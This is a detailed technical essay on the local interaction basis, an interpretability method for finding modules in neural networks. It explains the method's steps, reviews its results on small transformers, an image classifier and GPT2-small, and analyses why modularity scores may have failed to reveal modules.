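Their first principal component is about 2.22x₁ + 1.93x₂, so the first rotation leaves the two chains mixed. After rescaling, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the Jacobian determines the axes. A typical change in x₁ moves the outputs by 2 and a typical change in x₂ moves them by 1, so the Jacobian's right singular vectors lie along x₁ and x₂. Step 8 then restores their original sizes, and the two chains are separate again.

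Now suppose the hidden layer has two more neurons. One duplicates an existing neuron, and the other copies a third input that the outputs ignore. The duplicate adds no new direction of variation, so step 3 removes the redundancy. The other neuron might vary enough to dominate the first principal component, but it has no effect on the outputs, so step 7 removes it.

### Which changes leave the basis alone

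In their companion paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that an earlier version of the basis stays the same under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates that the next weights undo. The same argument works for LIB in every layer before the last. Whitening gives the activations equal variance in all directions, so the original and changed layers can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The Jacobians transform in the same way, so the singular vectors pick out the same directions in both layers.

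This covers the rotations and rescalings that lowered Q in the two-chain network, and also the mixing of synchronised neurons, as long as those neurons stay synchronised on the data.

The axes can still flip sign, which is harmless. Equal singular values are a bigger problem because they leave the axes undetermined. If x₁ and x₂ had the same standard deviation, the method could return any rotation of the two, including the one that mixes the chains completely.

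### Linear layers and what is unproved beyond them

For linear networks, the companion paper also proves that the method removes every interaction except one per unit. Let W be the weights from a whitened layer to the last layer, with the singular value decomposition

W = PΣQᵀ.

The last layer's covariance matrix is WWᵀ = PΣ²Pᵀ, so its principal components are the columns of P. Its new activations are PᵀWf̃ = ΣQᵀf̃, where f̃ is the whitened activation vector. The right singular vectors of the Jacobian are the columns of Q, so after rotating and scaling, the earlier layer's new activations are also ΣQᵀf̃. The matrix between the two layers is therefore diagonal, and each unit passes its value to exactly one unit in the next layer. The same argument applies to each earlier layer.

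These chains follow the principal components of the output, which need not correspond to separate jobs. If the two outputs of the copying network had equal variance and a positive correlation, one chain would carry their sum and the other their difference. The graph would have two perfect modules, but neither would copy a single input. Any linear network splits into separate chains, whatever its task, so the proof shows that the method simplifies interactions, not that it finds meaningful modules.

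In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from input to input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that its singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any single input, but they have not proved that the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians do the same for a whole dataset. They call this a guess, based on a similar procedure for decomposing arrays with more than two dimensions.

The guess can produce new units that match none of the directions the next layer uses. Suppose that, after whitening, the next layer depends on one direction for half of the inputs and equally strongly on a direction 45 degrees away for the other half. The first singular vector lies halfway between them, 22.5 degrees from each, and the second is perpendicular to the first.

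The procedure also makes its units uncorrelated over the data. Real features often occur together, as French text and accented letters do, so LIB may be unable to return a basis that represents both faithfully.

### Looking at the next layer or the last

The earlier version, the global interaction basis, uses the Jacobian to the final layer instead of the next layer. It came from trying to find directions of zero curvature in the loss. A weight's contribution to the curvature depends on the activation it receives and on how strongly its output affects the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that these two factors can be averaged separately and that each layer can be treated on its own. Under these assumptions, the curvature splits into one matrix for activations and one for gradients, and a basis that makes both diagonal shows the directions of zero curvature. They acknowledge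 that both assumptions are strong.

The local version also partly accounts for the final output, because the next layer's basis already excludes irrelevant directions and scales the rest by importance. But it can keep a direction that the global version drops. Suppose unit A affects unit B only on French text, while B affects the output only on English text. The local method keeps A because each step has an effect on some inputs. The global method drops A because no input lets A affect the output.

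The researchers chose the local version mainly because it needed less computation and gave similar results in their tests. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies nearly the same calculation as the global version to a physics model, averaging JᵀJ to the model's output over 8,000 events. As a useful safeguard, it keeps a direction only if that direction appears again in separate data.

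Both versions rely on derivatives, which can miss large effects. When an attention head puts almost all its weight on one position, for instance, a small change to its inputs hardly alters the result, though a large one might. According to a reply under Apollo Research's summary of the method, measuring gradients along a whole path from a baseline gave similar results. (Apollo Research is the organisation that developed LIB.)

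### Fitting a transformer into layers

LIB needs each layer to be a function of the one before it, but a transformer's residual stream runs alongside its attention and ReLU-style layers. The researchers therefore combine the stream and the parallel activations into a single vector, which contains everything the next layer can use.

Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by a quantity that depends on all of them, so treating it as a single step would make every unit interact with every other. The researchers split it into two steps, first calculating the variance as a separate unit and then dividing by its square root, so that all the shared influence passes through that one unit.

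Attention also lets a unit at one position in the text affect units at later positions, so the Jacobian needs entries for pairs of positions as well as pairs of units. To save time, the researchers multiply the next layer's values at each position by a random sign, add them up, and calculate the gradient of the sum. In the square of this gradient, the wanted terms are always positive, while the cross terms have random signs and tend to cancel over many texts. For a text of 1,024 tokens, this replaces 1,024 gradient calculations per unit with one. For GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters, the second rotation still took about 24 hours of GPU time on 512,000 tokens.

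### Measuring the edges

The nodes of the interaction graph are the new units, and edges join units in neighbouring layers. The weights can't serve as edge strengths, because the function between two layers is generally nonlinear in the new coordinates. The researchers use integrated gradients instead. On input x, the contribution of unit j to unit i in the next layer is

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ at z = αf(x)) dα,

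where f(x) lists the layer's activations and F is the function that turns them into the next layer's. In words, we raise all the activations together from zero to their actual values, average the derivative along the way, and multiply it by the activation of unit j.

For example, suppose unit i multiplies two activations, 3 and 2, to get 6. The derivative with respect to the first is 2 at the end of the path, so using that value alone would give a contribution of 3 × 2 = 6. The second would also contribute 6, making the total 12, twice the actual result. Along the path, the derivative with respect to the first rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1, so its contribution is 3. The second also contributes 3, which gives the correct total of 6. For a ReLU layer, the derivative stays the same along the path, so calculating it once at the end is enough.

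Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post, defends this choice with five requirements:

- The contributions depend only on the function, and not on how the network implements it.
- They add up to the receiving unit's activation.
- A unit with no influence gets zero.
- The contributions to a weighted sum of units are the weighted sum of the separate contributions.
- If one axis points along the activation vector, that axis gets all the credit.

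The first four allow any method that follows a suitable path from a baseline to the actual activations, or an average of such methods. The fifth allows only the straight path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found problems with earlier uniqueness claims and repaired them by adding a requirement. LIB uses zero as its baseline, but Apollo Research had no principled way to choose between zero and alternatives such as the average activation.

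To get one edge strength for the whole dataset, the researchers take the root mean square:

Eᵢⱼ = √(average over inputs of Aᵢⱼ(x)²).

Taking the root mean square keeps opposite effects on different inputs from cancelling, as they would in a plain average. If a unit contributes 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half, its average contribution is zero, but its root mean square is 2. In a transformer, some cancellation remains because the formula adds contributions from different text positions before squaring. Rare interactions get weak edges. A contribution of 1 on one input in 10,000, and zero on the rest, gives an edge of 0.01.

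The team previously tried to attribute a measure of each unit's size over the whole dataset, but found counterexamples. In the notes to its code, *rib (LIB)*, the team calls the current combination of basis and edges the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

### Removing edges

An edge's strength can differ from the effect of removing it. In the multiplication example, each activation contributes 3, but setting either to zero reduces the result by 6. The researchers therefore remove edges to test how many the network needs.

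To remove the edge from unit j to unit i, the method runs the layer twice, once with j set to zero and once with j intact. It takes the value of i from the first run and the values of all the other units in the next layer from the second, then passes these combined values through the rest of the network. Unit j can no longer influence i directly, but it still influences everything else in the next layer. Because the method subtracted the averages at the start, setting a unit to zero means setting it to its average.

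They remove the weakest edges first and look for the fewest they can keep while holding the accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. Two layers of 768 units have 589,824 possible edges, so rather than try every number, they repeatedly halve the range of possible answers, which takes about 20 rounds.

The resulting count measures how sparse the interactions are in a basis, and one can calculate it for principal components in the same way as for LIB. Its accuracy depends on the ranking, because if a weak edge is essential, the search has to keep every stronger edge as well. Removing many edges at once can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, which is a risk in most experiments of this kind.

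### Searching the graph for modules

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted modules with low node-connectivity, which is the smallest number of units whose removal would disconnect a module from the rest of the graph. If one unit in a module feeds fifty units outside it and the module has no other outside links, the node-connectivity is one, even though fifty edges cross the boundary. This measure fits the earlier argument that modules lose freedom for each variable they share.

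Because node-connectivity is expensive to calculate, they search for a partition with a high modularity score Q instead. Following the logarithmic rule from the companion paper, they give each edge the weight

log(Eᵢⱼ / E₀),

where E₀ is the weakest edge that the network needs to keep its accuracy high, according to the ablation test. This supplies the cutoff that the theory left open, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy the network may lose.

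The Leiden algorithm carries out the search by moving nodes between groups when this raises Q, refining the groups, then treating each group as a single node and repeating the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) developed it in *From Louvain to Leiden* after finding that the popular Louvain algorithm could return groups whose members were barely connected. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected, which would make them poor modules. Leiden guarantees that every group is connected, but not that the partition has the highest possible Q. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this stage as a proof of concept.

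### No more units than dimensions

LIB's most important assumption is that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Every step rotates, rescales or drops axes, so a layer of 1,000 neurons yields at most 1,000 units, not counting the constant one. LIB can find features that don't line up with neurons, but it can't separate features in superposition.

With three features 120 degrees apart in two neurons, for example, LIB returns at most two perpendicular units. As we saw earlier, any axis in that plane responds to at least two of the three features, so both units are polysemantic. In the network with six circuits on four neurons, LIB returns at most four units, which is too few for any clustering algorithm to put each circuit in its own module.

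The researchers knew that superposition was a serious possibility when they designed the method. Apollo Research explains that they wanted to test the simplest version of the theory first and to make a different bet from others in the field. They also recognised that a layer could have superposition in some parts of its activation space and ordinary coordinates in others.

The two main steps don't depend on this assumption when they only prepare activations for a sparse autoencoder, which can learn more directions than the layer has dimensions. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports that whitening activations first makes the learned features more interpretable but modestly reduces reconstruction quality. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a Jacobian to emphasise directions that affect later layers before training the autoencoder. Unlike LIB, it averages the Jacobians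 before taking the singular value decomposition, so a direction with opposite effects on different inputs can seem unimportant.

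## What the local interaction basis found

Bushnaq and colleagues tried LIB on a small transformer that adds numbers, a small image classifier and two language models. In each case they compared it with the layer's principal components to test whether LIB's second rotation is worth adding. The rotation clearly helped on the image classifier, had mixed results on addition and made little difference on the language models.

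### Addition modulo 113

The first task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This is a convenient test because earlier work had already established how transformers tend to solve it. They place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and calculate waves such as

cos(2πk(x + y)/113),

where the whole number k is the wave's frequency. One frequency is enough in principle, but networks usually combine several, which makes them more confident in the right answer. Different frequencies should have little to do with one another, so each should form its own module.

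The researchers trained five one-layer transformers from different random starting weights. Each had a 128-dimensional residual stream and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. All five learned to compute every sum correctly, including those left out of training.

Any unit's activation in such a network can be written as a sum of waves, so one can calculate how much of its variance each wave explains. By this measure, LIB units were not clearly purer than principal components. Among the ten most important units in each layer, the researchers counted those where a single wave explained more than 90% of the variance. Across the five models, LIB had 74 such units and the principal components had 68, but with one model excluded, the principal components led 63 to 61.

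LIB did better at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. The researchers checked the first 25 units between the attention layer and the layer of ReLU neurons (the MLP layer) in each model for units that received input but had no visible connection to anything later. Counting roughly by eye, they found about 14 among the principal components and three among the LIB units. The principal components also had many more idle units just before the output, but this advantage for LIB is less impressive because the next step is a single matrix multiplication, and one could simply calculate the principal components after it.

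To measure sparsity, the researchers counted the edges each network needed to keep its accuracy above 99.9%. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than the principal components in all five models, but across the MLP layer it needed fewer in only three. In one of the models, LIB needed 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer, out of about 16,000 possible edges for each. The global version of the basis needed 131 and 82.

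The search for modules worked best on one model, where the modules mostly matched the frequencies. The researchers say openly that they picked this model because it was the simplest of the five. They also changed a setting of the Leiden algorithm, the resolution γ, from its default of 1 to 0.5. The resolution multiplies the part of Q that represents chance:

Q = (e₁ − γa₁²) + (e₂ − γa₂²) + …

Merging two groups raises this score if the edges between them carry more than 2γa₁a₂ of the total edge weight. If each group has a tenth of the edge ends, the threshold is 2% when γ is 1 and 1% when γ is 0.5, so a lower resolution produces fewer, larger modules.

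The modules were less clear in the other models, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the algorithm did not reliably do what they wanted. This matters for the language models too, because nobody has a known correct answer to compare their modules with. On the addition task, researchers can check whether a resolution of 0.5 gives sensible modules by comparing them with the known frequencies.

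The number of modules to look for depends on training as well as the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers on addition modulo 53 and found that they kept adding frequencies long after they had solved the task, until they were using nearly all of the 26 possible. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had learned to generalise, they continued to use only a few.

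### One direction for animals and vehicles

The image classifiers were five fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. They reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, not far above the 41% that logistic regression gets from the raw pixels. The networks therefore probably rely on simple cues, such as hue and brightness, and hardly at all on shapes.

LIB gave sparser interactions than the principal components between every pair of layers in all five networks. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The two hidden layers have 3,600 possible edges between them, so more than 99% of these could be removed. However, this test measures only accuracy. The networks get more than half of the images wrong, and a pruned network could make different mistakes at the same rate. The behavioural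 loss from Bushnaq and colleagues' companion paper, which compares a network's outputs with those of the original network, would be a stricter test.

One path of thick edges ran through the whole graph, and all the units on it distinguished animals from vehicles. The researchers measured how well each unit did this by its AUROC, the probability that a random image from one category scores higher than a random image from the other. The whole network's AUROC was 0.946, and a single LIB direction in the final layer reached 0.932. LIB found one such direction in every layer, even among the input pixels, whereas the principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

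The animal or vehicle label explains only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise, or the direction could have a second function. The researchers therefore set each image's activation along this direction to the average for the image's true category. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

This is about as much as one could hope for. The network puts 88.2% of images in the right category and 47.6% in the right class, so when the category is right, the class is right about 54% of the time. If the correction fixed the category of every image and changed nothing else, accuracy should rise to roughly 54%, assuming the miscategorized images are no harder than the rest. The variation that the correction erased probably contributed little to distinguishing cats from frogs.

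This chain of units is the closest thing to a module with a known function in the experiments. But the researchers didn't report a partition of the graph or test whether the network could still make its other distinctions without the chain. The chain is also the main support for their conclusion that LIB gives more interpretable units than principal components on small networks, since LIB showed no consistent advantage on the addition models.

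### GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M

The two language models were GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The researchers focused on GPT2-small because it is larger.

The first four LIB units are interpretable and track position in the text. One detects the first token, another increases steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall like waves. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these four units. But the principal components gave very similar results, so the second rotation did not help for these units.

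Randomly chosen units were much harder to understand. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as Tupperware, but other examples didn't fit the pattern. For another, most of the top examples were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and some of the rest were surnames beginning with H. Neither description explained the text that moderately activated each unit. A few odd documents can dominate the extreme examples, so a unit can look interpretable if one checks only those. The LIB units were no more interpretable than the principal components, and the researchers' impression was that features from sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret than either.

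The interaction graph revealed little more. In the sixth block of GPT2-small, the units for first token and position had strong edges to most of the attention layer's outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. Apart from the separate variance unit, the layer normalisation steps mostly connected each unit to one other, as intended. The remaining edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by inspection.

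For the sparsity test, the researchers removed as many interactions as they could without raising the model's loss by more than 0.1. An increase of 0.1, which they call relatively large, lowers the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 10%. This limit let them remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small, both with LIB and with principal components. LIB was slightly sparser in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. In their summary, Bushnaq and colleagues say that interaction sparsity did not increase at all in GPT2-small.

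Removing 95% of the edges between two layers of 768 units would still leave about 29,000, or 38 for each unit in the second layer. Removing 80% would leave about 118,000, or 154 for each unit.

In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than the principal components in every attention and MLP layer. This could be because the model is smaller or because LIB had more data. The researchers calculated the second rotation from 50,000 texts for TinyStories-1M but only 500 for GPT2-small. They did not try more data on GPT2-small because they thought the graph would still be too dense for a detailed search for modules, even if the share of removable edges rose from 80% to 90%.

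### No modules, but no scores either

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of modularity in the LIB graphs of language models. They give no numbers to support this. They say they test the language models for both sparsity and modularity, but the relevant section reports only the removal of edges. The main text and appendices give no value of Q for any network, no partition of a language model's graph, and no comparison with a shuffled graph.

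So the result is much weaker than a measurement showing no modules. Q might have been close to zero, or fairly high for groups that made no sense to the researchers. Their remark about density suggests they may also have thought a thorough search wasn't worthwhile. Filan and colleagues' results for neurons were modest, but they included scores and shuffled baselines that others can check.

The edge counts are better documented, but they cannot take the place of a module score, because a graph can be very sparse without having modules. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, which allows 10,000 edges. Here are four ways to keep only 1 or 2% of them, with all the edges equally strong:

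| Pattern of edges | Number of edges | Highest Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit feeds one unit in the next layer | 100 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus an extra unit that feeds all 100 | 200 | 0.44 |
| A single unit feeds all 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each unit feeds two units, so that the edges form one closed ring | 200 | 0.86 |

The first and third patterns have the same number of edges but nearly opposite scores. In the third, suppose a group contains the central unit and a share s of the units it feeds. The group has s of the edges inside it and (1 + s)/2 of the edge ends, so it adds

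s − ((1 + s)/2)² = −((1 − s)/2)²

to Q, which is never positive. Groups without the central unit contain no edges at all, so they can only lower the score.

GPT2-small has several units of this kind, including those for position and variance. The second pattern shows that one such unit can cut Q by more than half even when all the other units form separate chains. This is awkward for the method because Q is only a stand-in for node-connectivity, by which a single shared unit would be a weak link. Clustering the rest of the graph without the position and variance units would be interesting.

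The ring, by contrast, scores high even though it has no natural boundaries. Its best partition cuts it into 14 short arcs and scores 0.86, but moving every cut along by one unit gives the same score. A high Q in the LIB graph would therefore have needed a baseline too.

### The researchers' explanation and later work

Bushnaq and colleagues speculated that LIB failed on language models because these models have more features than dimensions, contrary to LIB's assumption. Other explanations are possible. They remained optimistic about the underlying theory and hoped to extend the method to overcomplete sets of directions.

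A later forum post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, keeps the same goal. It argues that the right features give the model's graph the fewest edges, with separate modules for circuits that do different things, and that one can't find these features by studying each layer's activations in isolation. LIB partly avoids that mistake because it uses gradients as well as activations. By the time of the post, however, Apollo Research was trying to split up the weights directly.

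Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the LIB module test on a later model, so the evidence on language models still comes from two small ones. A repeat could use the public code, *rib (LIB)*, which includes scripts for building the graph and removing its edges.

Several later studies partly resemble LIB but address different questions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the modularity of graphs for models including Qwen3-4B-Base, but the nodes are whole attention heads. A head can have several unrelated functions, so these scores could miss modules, as scores for neurons can.

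Schiffman combines activations and Jacobians much as LIB does, but looks for the directions that matter for one chosen task. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb, and flipping the activations along that direction reversed the choice. So this combination can find meaningful directions in language models, at least when the researcher specifies the task in advance. LIB had to find directions for everything the model does at once. But a direction that controls one task is not yet a module, because a module must also interact weakly with the rest of the network.

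In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues dropped the assumption that LIB's creators blamed. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs, with a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of features. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, this made the interactions much sparser than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, and reconstructed the activations only slightly less accurately. The interactions were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so training must contribute some of the sparsity. These results concern the number of interactions within a single layer and don't show whether the features form modules.

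## Whether the network or the measurement lacks modules

Bushnaq and colleagues blamed superposition for LIB's failure on language models, but other explanations fit. The researchers may have pooled the edges over too many kinds of text, a few units may have linked everything together, or the score may have been misleading. The models may also not be modular. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what would reveal modules.

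### Too few units

LIB returns no more units than a layer has dimensions, so if the layer represents more features than that, some circuits have to share units.

The six circuits on four neurons show how this affects LIB. Suppose exactly one circuit is active on every input, and all six are equally common. The four activations then always add up to 2, so they vary in only three dimensions, and LIB returns three units. Once we subtract the averages, circuits AB and CD push the activations in opposite directions, as do AC and BD, and AD and BC. These three lines are at right angles to each other, so LIB could give each opposed pair its own unit, and the graph would have three separate modules with two circuits in each. But the three directions have equal variance and equal effects on the outputs, so LIB's criteria don't distinguish them from any rotation of them. Most rotations connect every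 unit to all six circuits.

Missing units can therefore merge modules or blur them completely. The damage would be limited if features overlapped only within their own module, because each module would still have its own part of the space. But overlaps are more likely between modules than within them, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and features in the same module are often active together.

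If this explanation is right, modules should appear in the same language models when researchers analyze them using more units than dimensions, such as sparse autoencoder features. LIB should also work on networks without superposition.

### Edges pooled over all texts

LIB gives each pair of units one edge strength for the whole dataset, the root mean square over all inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues left other averages to future work.

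Suppose two neighbouring layers have four units each, and every contribution has strength 1. On French text, units 1 and 2 feed units 1 and 2 of the next layer, and units 3 and 4 feed units 3 and 4. On computer code, units 1 and 3 feed units 1 and 3, and units 2 and 4 feed units 2 and 4. The graph for either kind of text has two separate modules and a Q of 0.5. If half of the inputs are French and half are code, edges that appear in both graphs keep a strength of 1 in the pooled graph, and the others have a strength of 0.71. The best division of the pooled graph into two equal groups has a Q of only 0.21.

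The logarithmic weights make this worse. An interaction of strength 1 that occurs on one input in a hundred gets an edge of 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.001, this edge has two-thirds the logarithmic weight of an equally strong interaction that occurs on every input. Two circuits that rarely interact can therefore look closely connected.

If pooling different kinds of text hides the modules, a graph from a single kind of text should be more modular than the pooled graph. Researchers should keep the basis fixed at first when comparing them. A narrow set of texts uses fewer features, so a new basis for it might suffer less from superposition. They should also compare each graph with its own shuffled copies, since narrow data will probably leave fewer edges, and sparse graphs score higher by chance.

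### Units that connect to everything

In most layers of GPT2-small, about four units track position, and each layer normalisation adds a unit for the variance. The unit for the first token influences the variance most, because GPT2 gives that token an unusually large activation vector. A partition has to put each of these units into one group, so their edges to all the other groups lower Q.

These units would reduce measured modularity only slightly under node-connectivity, the measure the researchers originally wanted. If only the four position units link two modules at a given layer, removing those four units separates the modules, even if the units have hundreds of edges. Q could therefore miss modules that node-connectivity would reveal.

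But these units can't account for most of the density. On average, a unit on the output side of an attention or MLP layer in GPT2-small needs about 38 to 154 incoming edges. At most four of these, or 3% to 11%, come from the position units. The variance units take part only in the normalisation steps. Unless there are many other shared units, removing the known ones would leave most of the graph intact. The test would still be easy to run, because it needs no new graph.

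### How the score can mislead

In their companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed searching for the partition with the smallest sum of logarithmic weights between modules. Taken literally, this has a trivial solution, which is to put everything into one module. Q avoids this by subtracting the weight expected by chance, but its results depend on how chance is modeled and on how well the search works.

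Random graphs can have a surprisingly high Q. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, connected 200 nodes at random, with about four links per node. The best partition typically had a Q of about 0.49, with seven groups of about 36 internal links each, while a random group of that size would have only eight. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some happen to put many of the links inside groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, mention that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually counts as a clear sign of modules, but warn that Q is meaningless unless compared with that of a random graph of the same size.

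For S nodes with an average of k links each, Guimerà and colleagues give the approximate score of a random graph as

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) · (2/k)^(2/3).

The formula gives 0.8 for 100 nodes with two links each. For two layers of 768 units, it gives about 0.13 with 38 links per unit and about 0.05 with 154. These figures are rough because the formula ignores layers and edge strengths, but they suggest that even a Q of 0.2 might have been interesting in GPT2-small. Differences in sparsity also complicate comparisons between bases. If LIB needs half as many edges as the principal components, its random-graph Q is about 60% higher, so a higher measured Q for LIB could reflect sparsity alone.

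Besides the false modules that chance fluctuations can create, modularity maximization can miss real modules because of its resolution limit. Fortunato and Barthélemy consider a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected nodes, and a single link between neighbouring groups. Treating each group as a module gives a modularity Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) explain in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that merging two groups raises Q whenever they have more links between them than expected by chance. In this ring, the number expected between neighbouring groups is 0.73, so a single link is enough for merging them to raise Q.

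In a graph with L links, two equal groups that are barely connected can merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. For groups with many outside links, the limit can be as high as L/4. If the GPT2-small graph covered all 24 attention and MLP layers, it would have about 0.7 to 2.8 million links, so the first limit would be roughly 600 to 1,200 internal links. A circuit with five units in every layer, each feeding all five in the next, has about 600 links, so a single stray link could cause it to merge into a larger group.

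This calculation treats all edges as equally strong. Good and colleagues show that a weighted graph can avoid the limit if each group spreads the weight of its outside edges evenly over all the other groups. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that Q is also extremely sensitive to individual connections.

Even when the correct partition scores highest, many others may score nearly as well. With 20 equal groups, merging any two lowers Q by at most 0.005. Good and colleagues calculate that there are between 2¹⁹ (about 500,000) and roughly 52 trillion such competing partitions, depending on how the groups are connected. In three metabolic networks, high-scoring partitions differed even in which nodes they put in the largest modules. A single run of the Leiden algorithm on a LIB graph could therefore miss the groups a researcher would recognise. It would be safer to run the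 search many times and keep only the groupings that recur, since Good and colleagues found that the partitions share some properties.

### Layers and cutoffs

Q's model of chance lets any node connect to any other, but units in the same layer of an interaction graph never share an edge. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, corrected this for graphs with two layers. Suppose a group holds a share a of the edge weight at the first layer's units and a share b at the second's. By chance, ab of the weight should lie inside the group, whereas the usual formula expects ((a + b)/2)². The difference is

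((a − b)/2)²,

which is zero when the group has equal shares of both layers. With two layers, the usual Q therefore penalises lopsided groups but treats balanced ones correctly.

In a network with many layers, the usual Q is also high for a division into stacks of consecutive layers. For example, a network with 13 equally wide layers has no modules if every unit connects equally strongly to every unit in the next layer, but dividing it into three stacks gives a Q of about 0.50. The score would be zero if the model of chance allowed edges only between neighbouring layers. If the network instead had two modules running through all 13 layers, with a fifth of the edge weight between them, the correct partition would score only 0.3, so the search would choose the stacks.

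Some evidence suggests that ignoring the order of nodes does little harm. *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda, 2015) compared ordinary Q with a version that accounts for the order, using citation networks and other graphs whose links all run in one direction along the order. Maximising either version gave partitions of similar quality. This may not carry over to the LIB graph, because its units connect only to neighbouring layers, whereas a paper can cite any earlier paper.

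The formula that Bushnaq and colleagues print compares only units in neighbouring layers but keeps the expected weight from the version without layers. For two layers, this is half the expected weight in Barber's version. Halving it has the same effect as setting the resolution to 0.5, which favours larger groups. The software may have calculated the usual score anyway.

The logarithmic cutoff can change the result even more. Suppose two equal groups have edges of strength 1 between units in the same group and 0.1 between units in different groups, with the same number of each:

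| Edge weight | Share of weight inside groups | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Logarithm, cutoff 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm, cutoff 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Logarithm, cutoff 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The cutoff depends on how much performance the researchers are willing to lose, and they called their limit for the sparsity test on language models arbitrary. A stricter limit on that loss keeps weaker edges, which lowers the score of the same modules. If faults in the score explain the negative result, modules should appear under other reasonable cutoffs or a layered model of chance, and they should recur across repeated searches.

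### The case that language models are not modular

The simplest explanation is that the network has no modules. The theory behind LIB allows for this, since a task may have no modular solution with low loss, or so many non-modular solutions that training usually finds one of them.

Another reason to expect dense interactions is that when one part of a network calculates something useful, training can let any later part use it, whatever its original purpose. Large programs that people have patched for decades often have similarly dense interactions, and they still work. Engineers restrict access between parts of a program so that other people can understand and change it, but an ordinary training loss doesn't reward such restrictions. Transformers make reuse especially easy because every layer can read everything that earlier layers have left in the residual stream.

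Predicting text may also require dense interactions. The next word depends on grammar, topic, tone and facts together, and these clues often change one another's meaning instead of simply adding up, so modules that handle different clues may need to interact. For example, "chat" is a cat in French and a conversation in English, so most circuits that deal with words need information about the language. A model could store a few such facts in shared units and still be fairly modular, but the boundaries between modules would disappear if thousands of these facts mattered and each affected a different mix of circuits. On this view, LIB's dense graphs describe the models correctly, and a better basis would help only a little.

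This is a serious possibility, and it fits the modest results for neurons, but dense interactions alone don't establish it. Between two layers of 768 units, 5% of the possible edges can form 20 completely separate groups, each with 38 or 39 units per layer and every internal edge present, which gives a Q of 0.95. With 20% of the edges, five separate, fully connected groups are possible, with a Q of 0.8. LIB could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small, so the number of remaining edges is compatible with either perfect modules or none.

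The search for neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B is some evidence against the most extreme version of this view, that every computation depends on everything else. On about a tenth of new prompts, a small group of neurons could account for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. A large part of the network could still be too interdependent to divide into such groups.

If language models are not modular, no choice of units, texts or score should reveal modules beyond chance, even with methods that reliably find modules elsewhere. A single method's failure to find modules is therefore weak evidence that language models lack them.

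### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control is a network with planted modules. Researchers could train ten small networks on unrelated tasks, place them side by side in one large network, and hide the boundaries with changes that preserve the large network's function. They could then add connections between the small networks, a few at a time, to see how much interaction there can be before the method fails to find the modules. If LIB failed before any connections were added, the fault would lie in its basis, its edges or its score, because the network would have clear modules and no need for superposition.

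The second version should pack more circuits into the network than fit on separate neurons. The hand-written network described earlier, with 557 rotation circuits in layers of 1,000 neurons, would be a convenient test. Its circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer in total, but LIB can return at most 1,000 units, not counting the constant one. If LIB found the planted modules without superposition but not with it, superposition would be a much more plausible explanation for the result on language models. That wouldn't prove the explanation, because LIB would also find no modules in a language model that had none.

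Researchers could test the basis itself by whitening a layer, rotating its axes at random, rebuilding the graph and measuring it again. This changes how the activations are described but not the network's function. For GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues compare LIB only with principal components, which LIB also uses in its first rotation. The two bases gave similar sparsity, which could mean that both are good or that both are bad. If researchers can also remove 80 to 95% of the interactions with random axes, that sparsity is not special to either basis.

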